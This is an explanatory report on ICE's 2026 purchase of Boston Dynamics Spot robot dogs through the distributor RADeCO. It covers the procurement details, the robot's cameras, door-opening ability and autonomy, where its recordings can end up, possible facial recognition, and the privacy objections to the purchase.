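# ICE's $2 million robot dog purchase and the privacy objections to it

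## What is ICE buying, and why did it cause concern?

On 27 August 2026 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests, detains and deports people inside the United States, disclosed plans to spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spot robot dogs, four-legged machines made by the Massachusetts company Boston Dynamics. ICE had listed the purchase in a public database of planned government purchases. Almost nobody reads the database, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026), but reporters found the listing within a day. Privacy and civil liberties groups objected in early September, and FedScoop reported their concerns about misuse, stored data and facial recognition in *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*. Terpstra (2026) reported in *New records detail ICE's plan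 for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* that ICE had a contract by the end of that month, and that the robots were meant to search places that could be hazardous to people, such as tunnels at the border with Mexico.

### The agency and the manufacturer

ICE is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which handles border control, immigration enforcement and other domestic security. Two other DHS agencies, the Secret Service and Customs and Border Protection, already have Spot. The Secret Service's robots patrolled President Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate in Florida in 2024, according to ABC News in *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (2026). ICE and DHS have both made statements about the new purchase, but they describe the robots' job slightly differently.

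Most of ICE's field work falls to two branches. Enforcement and Removal Operations finds, arrests and deports people, according to 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents*. Homeland Security Investigations is the detective arm, and its cases include smuggling tunnels and drug labs full of toxic chemicals, according to *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company* (Wriston and Chapin, 2026). A robot that checks a tunnel for gas is more obviously useful to the detectives than to the deportation officers most Americans have in mind when they talk about ICE. The agency ordered the robots for a separate office, Firearms and Tactical Programs, so it is unclear whose officers will operate them.

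Boston Dynamics is best known for Spot and for Atlas, a humanoid robot. South Korea's Hyundai Motor Group bought 80 percent of the company from the Japanese investor SoftBank in June 2021, in a deal that valued it at $1.1 billion (Boston Dynamics, 2021). SoftBank kept the rest, with the right to sell it to Hyundai if Boston Dynamics had not moved towards a stock market listing within four years. By July 2026, SoftBank's stake had fallen to 9.65 percent and it had exercised that right, according to *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect* (Lee, 2026).

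The buyout has since gone through, as Leggett (2026) reported on 18 November in *Hyundai acquires full ownership of Boston Dynamics*. The plan Lee described gave a quarter of the shares to the group's executive chair, Chung Euisun, personally rather than to Hyundai, but no outside shareholder remains who might press the company about its customers. ICE's money also matters little to the owners. Lee put the market's valuation of Boston Dynamics at around 30 trillion won (roughly $20 billion), and the hopes behind that figure rest mostly on Atlas working in car factories.

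### A dog in outline only

A robot dog is a machine that walks on four legs. Procurement officials call it a "quadruped unmanned ground vehicle", and ICE used that term in a market-research notice, according to *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push* (Caldwell, 2026). It resembles a police dog mostly in shape. ABC News noted that Spot, one such robot, cannot attack as a trained dog can. Spot has 360-degree cameras and can open doors with an optional extendable arm.

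Most ground robots run on wheels or tracks. Wheels are cheap and sturdy, and a wheeled robot does not fall over when its battery dies, but a plain wheel cannot roll up a kerb taller than its own radius. Bomb squads have long driven tracked robots up staircases, but tracks need a fairly continuous surface to grip, and they turn by skidding, which is awkward on a narrow landing. A leg needs only somewhere to put the next foot, so a walking robot can step over a pipe or pick its way through rubble. Boston Dynamics' machines have also drawn attention for getting back up after a fall, as Digital Today observed in *Hyundai Motor Group to buy SoftBank's remaining stake in Boston Dynamics*.

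Legs make a robot more expensive because it has many joints to power and must constantly keep its balance. Gizmodo's *ICE Wants a Boston Dynamics K9 Unit* gave a price of about $75,000 for each Spot. Legs would be a poor use of money on a flat warehouse floor. They are most useful in places built for people on foot, or not built for anyone. The same mobility bothers critics, because a robot that can get down into a smuggling tunnel can also climb the front steps of a house.

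Officers can operate such a machine remotely or autonomously. In remote operation, a person drives it with a handheld controller while watching its cameras. In autonomous operation, it follows a route or does a set task without a person steering each movement; The Next Web described operators sending Spot along a route mapped beforehand. The two modes overlap somewhat, because even a remotely driven Spot places its feet automatically while the driver only controls which way it walks. Automatic foot placement is very different from software choosing whom to follow, and some people alarmed by "autonomous" robot dogs conflate the two.

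ICE described what it wanted as a "remotely operated robotic capability", and its spokesperson told FedScoop that the technology would not replace officers or their judgement. Under the current plan, a person would control the robot, but these statements don't rule out having it patrol a fixed route on its own, which is an ordinary use of Spot.

A payload is equipment mounted on the robot, such as a zoom camera, a gas sensor or the arm, and it determines much of what a given Spot can do. Wriston and Chapin found that ICE's supplier, a Connecticut distributor called RADeCO, sells a version equipped for bomb disposal and for detecting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. That version is quite different from a Spot with a zoom camera and an arm, though a passer-by might struggle to tell them apart. Software is even harder for a passer-by to identify. Facial recognition, which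 compares a face in an image with stored faces to identify someone, needs no special hardware on the robot, because an agency can run it later on another computer using the recorded footage.

### Why ICE is not an ordinary buyer

The objections to this purchase have a lot to do with ICE being the buyer. Few people would mind if a fire brigade sent Spot into a burning warehouse.

Since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration has relied on technology in its push to increase arrests and deportations across the country. In April 2025, The Star's *How AI is aiding Trump's immigration crackdown* described facial recognition scanners in public areas and robotic dogs watching for human movement along the southern border. Robot dogs were therefore already part of immigration enforcement by August 2026, when ICE, which works largely away from the border, wanted its own.

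The agency has also grown very fast. *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (NHPR) reports that Congress gave it more than three times its annual funding in the summer of 2026, and *ICE buying robot dogs to help in Trump immigration enforcement operations* (Washington Examiner) reports that it is adding 10,000 deportation officers. The $2 million purchase is very small compared with a budget of that size. Critics who bring up ICE's spending are more concerned about what else the agency might buy and who would oversee those purchases.

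Immigration officers also shot dead Renee Good and Alex Pretti, both US citizens, in Minneapolis, and Gizmodo mentioned the killings in the first sentence of its article about the robots. The total number of deaths is unclear from coverage of the robots. Gizmodo wrote that ICE officers had killed "dozens" during Trump's second term but gave no source, while NHPR wrote of "several fatal ICE shootings". NHPR's vaguer wording is safer, and even several fatal shootings are enough to explain why a new piece of ICE equipment makes national news.

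A case from Chicago ties the shootings to surveillance more directly. ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *ICE plans to use robot dogs, electrified gloves, social media tracking* (2026) that immigration agents had watched Marimar Martinez's social media and tagged a post as a threat days before a federal agent shot her. The sequence does not show that the monitoring led to the shooting, but it helps explain why the same people often worry about both ICE's surveillance and its use of guns.

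The timing added to the concern. In the same week as the robot disclosure, ICE awarded a $16.7 million contract for 6,000 pairs of gloves that deliver an electric shock on contact with bare skin, more than eight times the most it planned to spend on robots. Hours earlier, The Next Web reported, sixteen senators led by Catherine Cortez Masto had asked the agency to drop the gloves, citing misuse of force in Los Angeles, Chicago, Minneapolis and elsewhere. ICE argued that the gloves would let officers gain control early and so avoid "more severe force", including firearms. DHS called it "despicable" for politicians to try to keep safety equipment from federal officers. Many outlets then covered the gloves and the robots in one story, which could have led readers to think of Spot as another device for subduing people, though ICE has described it as a device for looking into dangerous places.

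The government's general defence is that its officers are the ones in danger. In statements that ABC7 Los Angeles printed, DHS said that nearly 70 percent of ICE arrests were of people charged with or convicted of a crime in the United States, and that officers faced a 1,300 percent increase in assaults, a 3,300 percent increase in vehicle attacks and an 8,000 percent increase in death threats. In *ICE To Spend $2 Million On Strange New Kind Of K-9 Unit*, Berkemeyer cited the increases in assaults and vehicle attacks to argue for the robots, saying that an officer who can send a machine into a room first is less likely to get hurt there.

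That argument holds up well enough without the percentages, which are hard to interpret. An increase of 1,300 percent means fourteen times as many assaults, but DHS gave neither the starting number nor the dates it compared. The rise could have been from 10 to 140 or from 1,000 to 14,000. The arrest figure combines people convicted of a crime with people only charged with one, and by DHS's own count, about three in ten arrests involved neither a conviction nor a charge. These problems don't disprove the danger to officers, but the published numbers can't show how large it is or how much of it arises in places where a robot could go first.

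John Cohen, a former acting undersecretary for intelligence at DHS, told ABC7 Los Angeles that people "just don't trust" ICE and that the agency would have to be very clear about how it plans to use new technology. Distrust is also high in Massachusetts, Boston Dynamics' home state. Several cities there have moved to restrict ICE operations, and Governor Maura Healey recently signed a law to protect people from warrantless arrests, NHPR reported.

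### Purpose, ability and permission

Much of the coverage conflated three separate questions: what ICE says the robot is for, what it can do, and what the rules would allow.

The official accounts of the robots' purpose are fairly consistent in tone but less so in scope. DHS told ABC7 Los Angeles that the robots were for "border and infrastructure security". According to Berkemeyer, a senior DHS official told NBC News that they would not make arrests. Yet the Washington Examiner wrote of robot dogs joining "interior immigration enforcement operations", and ABC7 Los Angeles of ICE deploying them on the streets. Neither description matches the DHS statement, but ICE's own wording could cover both. Its spokesperson told WBUR, the Boston station whose report NHPR carried, that the robot could help in "hazardous, confined, or tactically uncertain environments". That includes tunnels, and might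 also include a house with a frightened family and possibly an armed man inside.

ICE's stated purposes for the robots do not determine what they are able to do. Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained to the press of "a camera-equipped canine that can open doors", which is an accurate description of a Spot with an arm but not evidence that ICE plans to open anyone's door with one. The scenario Cohen describes, in which robots scan crowds for people whose immigration status has expired, would require facial recognition as well as a camera, and ICE has not listed facial recognition among its purposes.

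The public knows least about what ICE officers are permitted to do with the robots. ICE told FedScoop that any technology it uses is consistent with "all applicable law enforcement policies" but did not name the policies. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots, but that rule doesn't limit what an unarmed robot may film. A Spot with the right payload can do what the earlier front-door example describes, though ICE has not said it wants to. Whether an officer may order it depends first on whether anyone inside has consented and whether a judge or only an immigration official signed the warrant.

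## What did ICE set out to buy, and what has it bought?

An acquisition forecast is a public notice of something a DHS agency expects to buy. It gives companies time to prepare an offer, and the agency can change or drop its plans without penalty. ICE titled its forecast of 27 August "Boston Dynamics SPOT Robots Procurement" and filled in the standard fields: the robots' purpose, their estimated cost, whether suppliers would compete, and when and where the work would happen. Most news stories covered the purpose and the price. The Next Web covered the other fields, which help explain what ICE did next.

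### The forecast

ICE wanted the robots for "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment" in places that might endanger its staff. Inspection and hazard assessment are fairly specific, but situational awareness, a police and military term for knowing what is going on around you, is much broader. A camera overlooking a protest provides it just as well as one in a tunnel. ICE also wrote that the robots would improve DHS's response to incidents in "dangerous, confined, unstable, or difficult-to-access areas". ICE referred there to the whole department, so it may have been considering lending the robots to other DHS agencies.

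Several reports give a more concrete list of uses: detecting hazardous gas, inspecting unexploded ordnance, investigating suspicious packages and exploring underground or confined spaces. Wriston and Chapin attributed the list to the forecast and credited ABC News with reporting it first. But FedScoop quoted a Boston Dynamics spokesperson naming the same four uses, in the same order, as typical jobs for Spot, so the list probably began as the manufacturer's description of how its customers in general use the robot. ICE may have copied that language into its form, or a reporter may have merged the two, in which case ICE's own statement of purpose was vaguer than many readers would think.

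ICE's spokesperson gave FedScoop a narrower purpose, calling the robots a tool for assessing dangerous situations before people go in. The spokesperson added that ICE constantly reviews what its officers need "to safely arrest and remove criminal illegal aliens", a remark about equipment in general, but made in reply to questions about robot dogs. Berkemeyer relayed a senior DHS official's assurance that the robots will not make arrests, but that would still allow officers to have a robot look through a house before they go in to arrest someone.

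The price range was $1 million to $2 million, including accessories and support. The top of that range became the headline figure, and Caldwell, citing NBC News, reported it as a minimum, "at least $2 million". ICE planned a firm fixed price contract, in which the supplier agrees to one price and absorbs any cost overruns. Fixed prices are normal for off-the-shelf goods. ICE may already have had a number in mind, as The Next Web inferred, but the number could just as easily have come from the supplier's quote.

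ICE entered "no" in the field for competition. It cited Subpart 13.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchases. Subpart 13.5 lets agencies use simplified procedures to buy commercial products, which are those companies already sell on the open market, even when they cost several million dollars. The procedures cut paperwork and waiting time, but they don't by themselves excuse an agency from seeking rival offers. To buy from a single company at this price, officials have traditionally had to explain in writing why no other company would do and get someone more senior to approve the explanation. ICE also bought its electric shock gloves without competition that week.

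ICE classed the robots as miscellaneous general-purpose machinery, so someone searching federal purchases for surveillance equipment could easily miss this one. The classification is not deceptive, since Army buyers have used the same category for Spot.

ICE planned to issue a solicitation, the formal request for offers, on 4 September and to award the contract before the financial year ended on 30 September. The work would finish in April 2027. Suppliers would have had eight days between the forecast and the solicitation, although The Next Web describes the forecast database as a place where buyers announce purchases months ahead. HigherGov's *Conductive Energy Weapons (CEW)* (2026), an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, shows that ICE also left little time when it planned to buy more than $100 million of Tasers. It published that forecast on 27 April and expected to issue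 the solicitation 18 days later, on 15 May. Federal agencies generally lose annual funds that they haven't committed by 30 September, which may explain the short timetable for the robots, though ICE has not given a reason.

### A market survey for a robot already named

On 28 August, one day after publishing a forecast with Spot in its title, ICE used a sources-sought notice, a public request for information from possible suppliers, to find out who could supply a robot dog. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, issued a similar notice in 2025, *Sources Sought for Quadruped Robot with Integrated Manipulator Arm*, to "conduct market research and identify potential sources" of commercial products that would meet its needs. ICE likewise used a generic term, "quadruped unmanned ground vehicles", and warned suppliers that it might never place an order.

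Sources disagree about when ICE posted its notice. Caldwell wrote that it went up on Friday 28 August, while FedScoop, writing in September, placed it "earlier this week", about a week later. Caldwell's date must be right for the first version, because her article had appeared by 29 August. FedScoop may have seen an updated notice or got the date wrong. Suppliers had a week to respond before the 4 September solicitation date by Caldwell's account, but almost no time by FedScoop's.

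ICE attached draft specifications, which Caldwell mentioned without listing any. Specifications for a machine like this normally set out its size, battery life, sensors and attachments, so they could show whether ICE asked for an arm, a long-range camera or image-analysis software. They could also show how open the survey was. Several manufacturers might qualify if ICE asked for a robot of roughly Spot's weight that climbs stairs of a certain height, but only Spot's manufacturer would qualify if ICE copied Spot's data sheet line by line.

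An agency may survey the market after naming the product it wants simply because officials need evidence for their file. If it plans to buy from one company, it has to show that it looked for others, and a public notice that draws no suitable replies is an easy way to do that. The Army has done this openly. In a notice that BidNet Direct lists as *SOURCES SOUGHT SYNOPSIS*, it asked small businesses to describe what they could offer and also stated its intent to buy Spot batteries from Boston Dynamics alone.

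The Army had a better excuse than ICE because it already owned a Spot and needed batteries that fit it. ICE was choosing a robot, and it knew that other machines could do some of the same work. It had recently spent about $78,000 on a ground robot from the Canadian company Icor Technology, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). The Icor robot can do jobs similar to Spot's and also release smoke bombs.

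An agency that has already settled on Spot may also use a survey to find out which seller offers the best package. Boston Dynamics sells the robot directly and through distributors, some of which add their own equipment. This explanation fits the outcome fairly well, because ICE bought its Spots from a distributor. But it is harder to reconcile with the "no" in the competition field, since two distributors of the same robot could have bid against each other.

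The Air Force also announced, in July 2026, that it would buy a robot dog for Dyess Air Force Base in Texas from a single supplier, according to GovContractFinder's *Quadrupedal Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (2026). The Air Force's notice cited the "Revolutionary FAR Overhaul", the government's current rewrite of the purchasing rules, so the subpart number in ICE's forecast may soon be out of date.

### The order ICE signed

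ICE signed a purchase order for $1,304,296 on Friday 25 September, four weeks after the forecast and five days before the financial year ended. The price was about two thirds of the $2 million in the headlines. Wriston and Chapin reported the order on 28 September after reviewing the federal contract record, and nearly everything public about it comes from their account.

The supplier was RADeCO, of Plainfield, Connecticut. HigherGov's *Radeco* carries the company's description of itself as a maker of air-sampling equipment for nuclear power stations, Department of Energy sites and emergency crews that also provides drone services. Robotics is not its main business, but Boston Dynamics has a page for it as a distributor. The Next Web had noted in August that Boston Dynamics had not said whether it would accept ICE's order. Because ICE bought through a distributor, Boston Dynamics never had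 to announce a decision.

The order covers "Cerberus Spot quadruped robots and accessories" for ICE's Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs. Cerberus is RADeCO's name for its customised Spot. According to Wriston and Chapin's summary of the company's product description, the package adds thermal, infrared and high-definition cameras for remote driving, longer-range radio equipment, updated controls and RADeCO's own detection software. The list does not include an arm, though ICE may have bought arms as accessories. One of critics' first complaints was that the robots could open doors, but the published details don't make clear whether these ones can.

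ICE justified buying from one company under a rule that applies when only that company can meet the agency's needs. RADeCO made the only offer. Wriston and Chapin also found that ICE never posted the purchase on the government's contract opportunities website, so if ICE issued the solicitation planned for 4 September, it seems to have sent it to RADeCO privately.

The claim that only RADeCO could meet ICE's needs is hard to defend if ICE needed only Spot, because Boston Dynamics does business with DHS directly. One of the department's training centres paid the company $28,000 for about a year's maintenance in February 2026, according to Federal Compass' *BOSTON DYNAMICS* (2026). RADeCO can also offer the Cerberus package, which Boston Dynamics presumably can't, with equipment for detecting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. So the justification probably depends on ICE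 needing that equipment.

Some of the package is easy to explain, since ICE's detectives investigate drug labs and tunnels. The radiological and nuclear part is stranger because, as Wriston and Chapin noted, that work has mainly belonged to Customs and Border Protection and other agencies. They could not establish why a tactical office wanted the full package, and ICE did not immediately answer their questions. Perhaps the office wanted one robot for every kind of emergency. Or officials may have wanted Spot quickly, and a package with a single seller made the paperwork easier. The written justification, if ICE prepared one, should give the reason.

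Whatever ICE's reason, the choice of package is better evidence of the robots' purpose than the phrase "situational awareness" in the forecast, because hazard sensors cost money and an agency that only wanted to film people on the street would have little use for them. But the cameras that help an operator steer around a chemical leak will also film anyone standing nearby.

The order runs until 24 November 2026, 60 days after ICE signed it, whereas the forecast had the work continuing until April 2027. ICE may have left out the longer-term support it first planned to buy, or it may have expected quick delivery. The published details of the order do not include the number of robots.

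### How many robots?

Reuters Events' *Spot takes nuclear O&M to parts other robots cannot reach* put the price of the basic Spot package at $74,500. At that price, the forecast's range would buy roughly 13 to 26 robots, which is how The Next Web arrived at a fleet in the low tens.

Government buyers rarely take the basic package, though. In April 2025 the Army paid $304,395 for two refurbished Spots with arms and accessories, according to GovContractFinder's *Qty two (2) ea. Boston Dynamics Refurbished Spot Robot Enterprise Packages* (2025). That is about $152,000 each, twice the list price.

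| Assumed price per robot | For $1 million | For $2 million | For the actual $1,304,296 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $74,500 (basic package) | 13 | 26 | 17 |
| About $152,000 (Army purchase) | 6 | 13 | 8 |

Seventeen is very unlikely, because it would leave less than $40,000 for all the accessories and everything RADeCO adds to each robot. Eight is more plausible but could still be too high, because the Cerberus carries hazard-detection equipment that the Army's robots may not have had, and ICE presumably bought new machines. RADeCO's price for a Cerberus isn't public, but ICE could have bought six at $200,000 each or five at $250,000.

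A fleet of five to eight therefore seems the best guess until ICE releases a count. Enforcement and Removal Operations, the deportation branch, has 25 field offices, so ICE could not give each one a robot. A fleet that small suits a specialist team that travels to unusual jobs, or a trial before a larger purchase, but not routine patrols in many cities at once. ICE would also have to pay for regular maintenance, because the robots have so many joints. The $28,000 that the DHS training centre paid gives some idea of the yearly bill, although the award summary does not give the number of robots covered.

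### Why Fort Benning?

The forecast listed Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia hundreds of miles from the Mexican border, as the place of performance. This is where a supplier will deliver goods or do the work. ICE did not explain the choice.

An earlier ICE purchase plan, the April forecast for Tasers, suggests a more ordinary answer. It names the Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs, which also bought the robots, as the buyer and Fort Benning as the place of performance. The office may receive or store equipment at the base, or train officers there, and the robots may be going to the same place as the Tasers.

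This inference rests on a single purchase plan, and another of the office's orders does not fit it. According to HigherGov (2025), the office placed an order in September 2025 worth up to $7 million for equipment "for agents and training courses", with St. Petersburg, Florida, as the place of performance. The place-of-performance field may sometimes give the supplier's location instead of the buyer's. The order attracted six bids, so the office does hold competitions for some purchases.

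If the inference is right, officers will collect the robots or learn to drive them at Fort Benning, which is little guide to where they will use them. The only location mentioned in connection with the contract itself is the tunnels under the Mexican border, which Terpstra gave as an example of the places ICE wants to search. An office that equips officers across the agency could also send the robots almost anywhere else.

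## What can the robot do, and what does it record?

The Cerberus is an ordinary Spot with RADeCO's additions. According to Boston Dynamics' current product page, *Spot*, the robot is 1.1 metres long and half a metre wide, walks at a height of about 61 cm, and weighs 33.8 kg (74.5 lb) with its battery. Its top speed is 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. A battery lasts about 90 minutes and takes an hour to recharge. Spot can carry up to 14 kg of equipment and climb 30-degree slopes and 30 cm steps, taller than almost any household stair.

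These figures suggest Spot is suited to the border tunnels that Terpstra mentioned, with some caveats. At full speed, Spot could travel a little over four kilometres into a tunnel and return on one battery, but it would probably lose its radio link long before it got that far. It needs more than 2 lux of light, which is very dim, to see the ground, so it has to carry lamps in an unlit tunnel. Its casing keeps out splashes and most dust, but Spot can't wade through a flooded passage.

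### Cameras it needs and cameras it can add

Spot has five pairs of stereo cameras around its body, according to Boston Dynamics' *About Spot*. Each pair measures distance by comparing two slightly different views, and together they cover the full circle around the robot out to about 4 metres. The cameras used to produce black and white pictures, but they now work in full colour, according to MFE IS, a reseller. Spot needs these cameras to walk, so an officer can't switch them off to protect someone's privacy, and ICE can only decide which pictures to save.

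The optional cameras have a much longer range. The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 with new Spot Cam* (2026) describes the Spot Cam 2, a set that Boston Dynamics released in January 2026. It combines a 4K camera that can turn, tilt and zoom in 25 times, a thermal camera, a panoramic camera and eight bright lights. Print that is barely readable from 2 metres without zoom is just as readable from about 50 metres at full zoom. Customers can also attach an acoustic imager, which finds leaks and faulty machinery by their sound.

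Boston Dynamics has also sold a package for police and other public agencies. The *Spot Government & Public Safety Kit* (2023) includes the arm, an older camera set with a 30-times zoom, a long-range radio and a tablet controller. The company suggests using the robot to talk with people during hostage situations, which requires a microphone and a speaker. Its partners sell chemical, biological and radiation sensors for the kit. The package weighs 50.5 kg, nearly 17 kg more than the bare robot, so the 14 kg payload limit apparently excludes some of the company's own equipment. In one tender listed by BidNet Direct, a public buyer asked for this kit, including the arm, and refused substitutes.

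Neither ICE nor RADeCO has made clear whether the cameras on ICE's robots are Boston Dynamics' models. The robots could also carry other equipment. Fortune (2024) reported that DHS has worked on a robot dog that jams wireless signals.

### How it opens a door

The arm reaches just under a metre and ends in a gripper with its own 4K camera and a depth sensor. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) explains how to open a door with the arm. The operator drives Spot to within 1.5 metres of the door, facing it squarely, and chooses "Open Door" on the tablet. The operator then touches the handle in the camera image and enters the hinge side, the handle type and whether to push or pull. The robot then works by itself. It grips and turns the handle, moves the door, blocks it with a front leg so it can't swing back, and walks through.

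If the robot fails to grip the handle, the operator can guide the gripper manually, then let Spot finish opening the door. A door without a latch is easier to open. Boston Dynamics' *Arm Services*, a guide for programmers, describes a command that has the robot lower its gripper and push such a door open with its wrist.

Spot can't open many kinds of doors. It can turn a handle, but this procedure doesn't unlock doors. The door must be between 76 and 101 cm wide and move with less than 70 newtons of force, about the weight of a 7 kg bag. Spot needs 1.8 metres of clear floor on the side it pushes from, or 2.3 metres on the side it pulls from, with no stairs in that space on either side. The depth sensor can't detect glass and may miss a black door or handle. Spot also can't manage a storm or screen door hung in the same frame as the main door.

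Many American houses have a locked front door behind a screen door, at the top of a few steps. Spot could climb the steps, but under the manual's limits it shouldn't try to open the door. It would have a much better chance with doors in the corridor of a block of flats, or inside a home that officers had already opened. The critics' complaint about doors therefore applies much more to some homes than others.

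The arm is also more dangerous in an occupied home than in a factory. Boston Dynamics warns that Spot can't detect people behind a closed door, and the robot stops detecting moving objects while it goes through a door, so it could hit a toddler standing on the other side.

Since January, Spot robots without an arm have been able to get through some doors. According to The Robot Report, they can use motion-activated doors, and doors with electronic access control once the customer has connected the robot to the building's system. Eighteen test customers had used the feature to open 2,500 doors. The feature would help ICE in its own buildings, but elsewhere the agency would usually need the owner's cooperation.

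### Who does the driving?

Spot's controller is a tablet with an 8-inch touchscreen and two joysticks. It can connect to Spot's Wi-Fi network. The radio in the public safety kit reaches further and can relay signals through other radios, which would help in a tunnel. Spot can also use a mobile phone network. Boston Dynamics advertises control "from six feet or six hundred miles away", so the driver may be far from the people in front of the camera.

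The robot balances itself and keeps a set distance from stationary obstacles. People are harder to avoid because they move. Boston Dynamics sells an extra unit with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, which lets Spot detect someone crossing its path, signal and keep away. Spot's obstacle avoidance covers only its body and legs, so it doesn't protect people from the arm.

When Spot works autonomously, it normally repeats a route it has walked before. An operator first drives it along the route while it records a map, and marks where it should take a picture or open a door. The starting point needs a printed marker similar to a QR code, which the robot uses to match its map to its surroundings. Spot can then walk the route alone and find a way around new obstacles.

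The software released in January added a security patrol. If Spot detects a person on its route, it stops, turns on its lights, takes zoom, panoramic and thermal pictures, sends an alert and carries on. Boston Dynamics' *A new perspective for facilities inspection* says that Spot can also change or end its route based on what it sees, "no operator needed".

If Spot loses its connection while someone is driving it, it should stop soon after, because it follows driving commands for only a short time unless the controller keeps renewing them. A robot patrolling a recorded route already has its map and instructions, so it may be able to continue. Customers can also set up an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors, but the robot then collapses and may tip over if it is on stairs. ICE has not disclosed which settings it uses.

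The two public descriptions of ICE's plan disagree about whether the robots would act on their own. In the notice that Gizmodo and ABC News quoted, DHS described a remotely operated tool. But the OECD's *ICE Plans to Deploy AI-Powered Robotic Dogs for Migration Operations* describes the robots as inspecting hazardous areas "autonomously". This is an entry in the AI incident database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Software wrote the entry from news coverage, and the OECD asks readers not to treat such entries as its official view.

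The evidence favours DHS's description, which comes from the buyer. The Cerberus package also includes cameras and radios meant for remote driving, and the jobs ICE has in mind suit a human driver better. Officers usually search a newly found tunnel or check a suspicious package only once, and Spot can't repeat a route through a place nobody has taken it before. The OECD entry is right that the machine has autonomous abilities, and ICE could use them to patrol a detention centre or an office car park every night, but nobody has produced evidence that it plans to.

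### Where a picture can end up

If an officer points the robot's zoom camera at a kitchen table, the picture may stay on the robot or go to as many as four other places, each with its own rules.

The robot encrypts everything on its internal storage. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), each Spot has its own key, and the company keeps no copy and can't decrypt the storage outside the robot. Encryption protects the pictures if someone steals the robot, but it doesn't protect anyone from the owner, whose staff have passwords. The panoramic camera in the 2023 kit streams video without saving it on the robot, so a recording exists only if something at the other end saves the stream.

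The robot often sends its data to a tablet. The manual for the robot's arm has instructions for copying data from the tablet through a USB-C cable or onto an SD card. Once an officer does that, the robot's encryption no longer protects the copy, and the copy's security depends on the card or computer holding it.

A buyer can also send pictures to its own server. Boston Dynamics sells one called Site Hub, which runs Orbit, the company's software for managing robots and reviewing their recordings. Site Hub and the robots can operate without an outside network connection, which a police agency might well prefer.

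The buyer can instead use Orbit in the cloud, on computers outside its own buildings. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, last updated on 15 January 2026, says this service may hold images, video, sound, site maps and users' names. The company promises not to look at the data without the customer's permission. It keeps the data for as long as the account is active, even if that is many years, and deletes them within ten days of the account closing. ICE has not disclosed whether it uses either version of Orbit.

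Boston Dynamics itself may receive two other kinds of data. One is service logs, which are detailed records that help its engineers find faults. They contain raw sensor data and may include images and sound, unless the customer had turned off the "Log Images" setting when the robot recorded them. The customer decides whether to send the logs, either automatically whenever the robot is online or one at a time. Boston Dynamics deletes them six months after upload if it no longer needs them for a repair or for improving its products. Improving products is a broad enough purpose that the company could keep some logs much longer.

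Only Boston Dynamics can open a service log, so ICE could send the company pictures of someone's home without being able to check which pictures the log contains. The notice advises customers to send only images and sound they are comfortable having engineers see or hear, but the people in the pictures don't get to make that choice.

Performance metrics are much less sensitive. They include how long the robot ran, how far it walked, how often it fell and when it lost its connection, but not images, sound or detailed 3D scans. Spot sends them automatically when it, its tablet or Orbit is online, though owners of the Enterprise model can turn this off. The company keeps them for as long as they help it improve Spot.

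Boston Dynamics can also log in to a robot remotely to fix it. The company promises to do so only with advance notice and the customer's consent, and customers can block the connection.

RADeCO's own software and controls could store or send data in ways that Boston Dynamics' documents don't cover. Boston Dynamics cautions that data may be unencrypted as it travels from Spot to an outside service, although the company's own Spot Cam is an exception.

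The time limits in the privacy notice apply only to copies that Boston Dynamics holds, so they don't require ICE to delete anything from its own servers, tablets or case files. FedScoop reported that privacy advocates asked how long ICE would keep the recordings. ICE didn't give a period in the statement FedScoop printed.

### Two ways to add facial recognition

Facial recognition software converts a face in a picture into a list of numbers, looks for similar lists made from stored photographs and returns the closest matches.

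One way is to run the software live, on a small computer mounted on the robot's back. Boston Dynamics lets only approved code run in Spot's built-in software, but add-on payloads like this computer run their own. Customers have been able to run outside image-recognition models on Spot's camera feed for years. *Spot Release 3.0 Gives Everybody's Favorite Quadrupedal Robot Edge AI Powers* described customers using models from the wider programming community to read gauges and check for overheating. A face-matching program would work in basically the same way, though it would need a good view of the face and access to a set of stored photographs. ICE could also run one on a Site Hub, where administrators can install their own software to process what the robots send back.

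The other way is to search the recordings later. An officer could save a still from the video and upload it to a system ICE already has. NPR's *ICE is spending millions of dollars on iris scanners* (2026) lists facial recognition among the tools DHS has collected. ICE also has a contract with Clearview AI, which calls its face-search product "an after-the-fact research tool", according to RSN's *The Powerful Tools in ICE’s Arsenal to Track Suspects — and Protesters*. ICE could do this without changing the robot or telling Boston Dynamics.

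Spot's patrol feature can detect a person and trigger an alert, but it doesn't identify them. Orbit can describe a scene in more detail. The Robot Report gives the example of software that uses written prompts to check Spot's pictures for spills or missing fire extinguishers. Neither feature matches faces, but the ability to search thousands of pictures for an object makes large collections of footage more useful.

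There is no public evidence that ICE's robots have facial recognition, and the published summary of RADeCO's package doesn't include it. Boston Dynamics said that the robots at the 2026 World Cup didn't have it, but those robots were for a different customer and had different equipment. ICE could show whether its robots can recognize faces live by publishing their specifications. It would still need to say whether its staff may run face searches on the recordings, which is probably the more important question because ICE already has the tools for such searches.

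### Ten minutes in a shared flat

A hypothetical case shows how much the robot could record in a short visit. Three families, nine people including four children, share a flat with four bedrooms, a kitchen and a living room. Officers are looking for one of the men and worry that he may be armed, so they open the front door and send in a Spot with a Spot Cam 2, a microphone, and gas and radiation sensors. It spends ten minutes going through the rooms.

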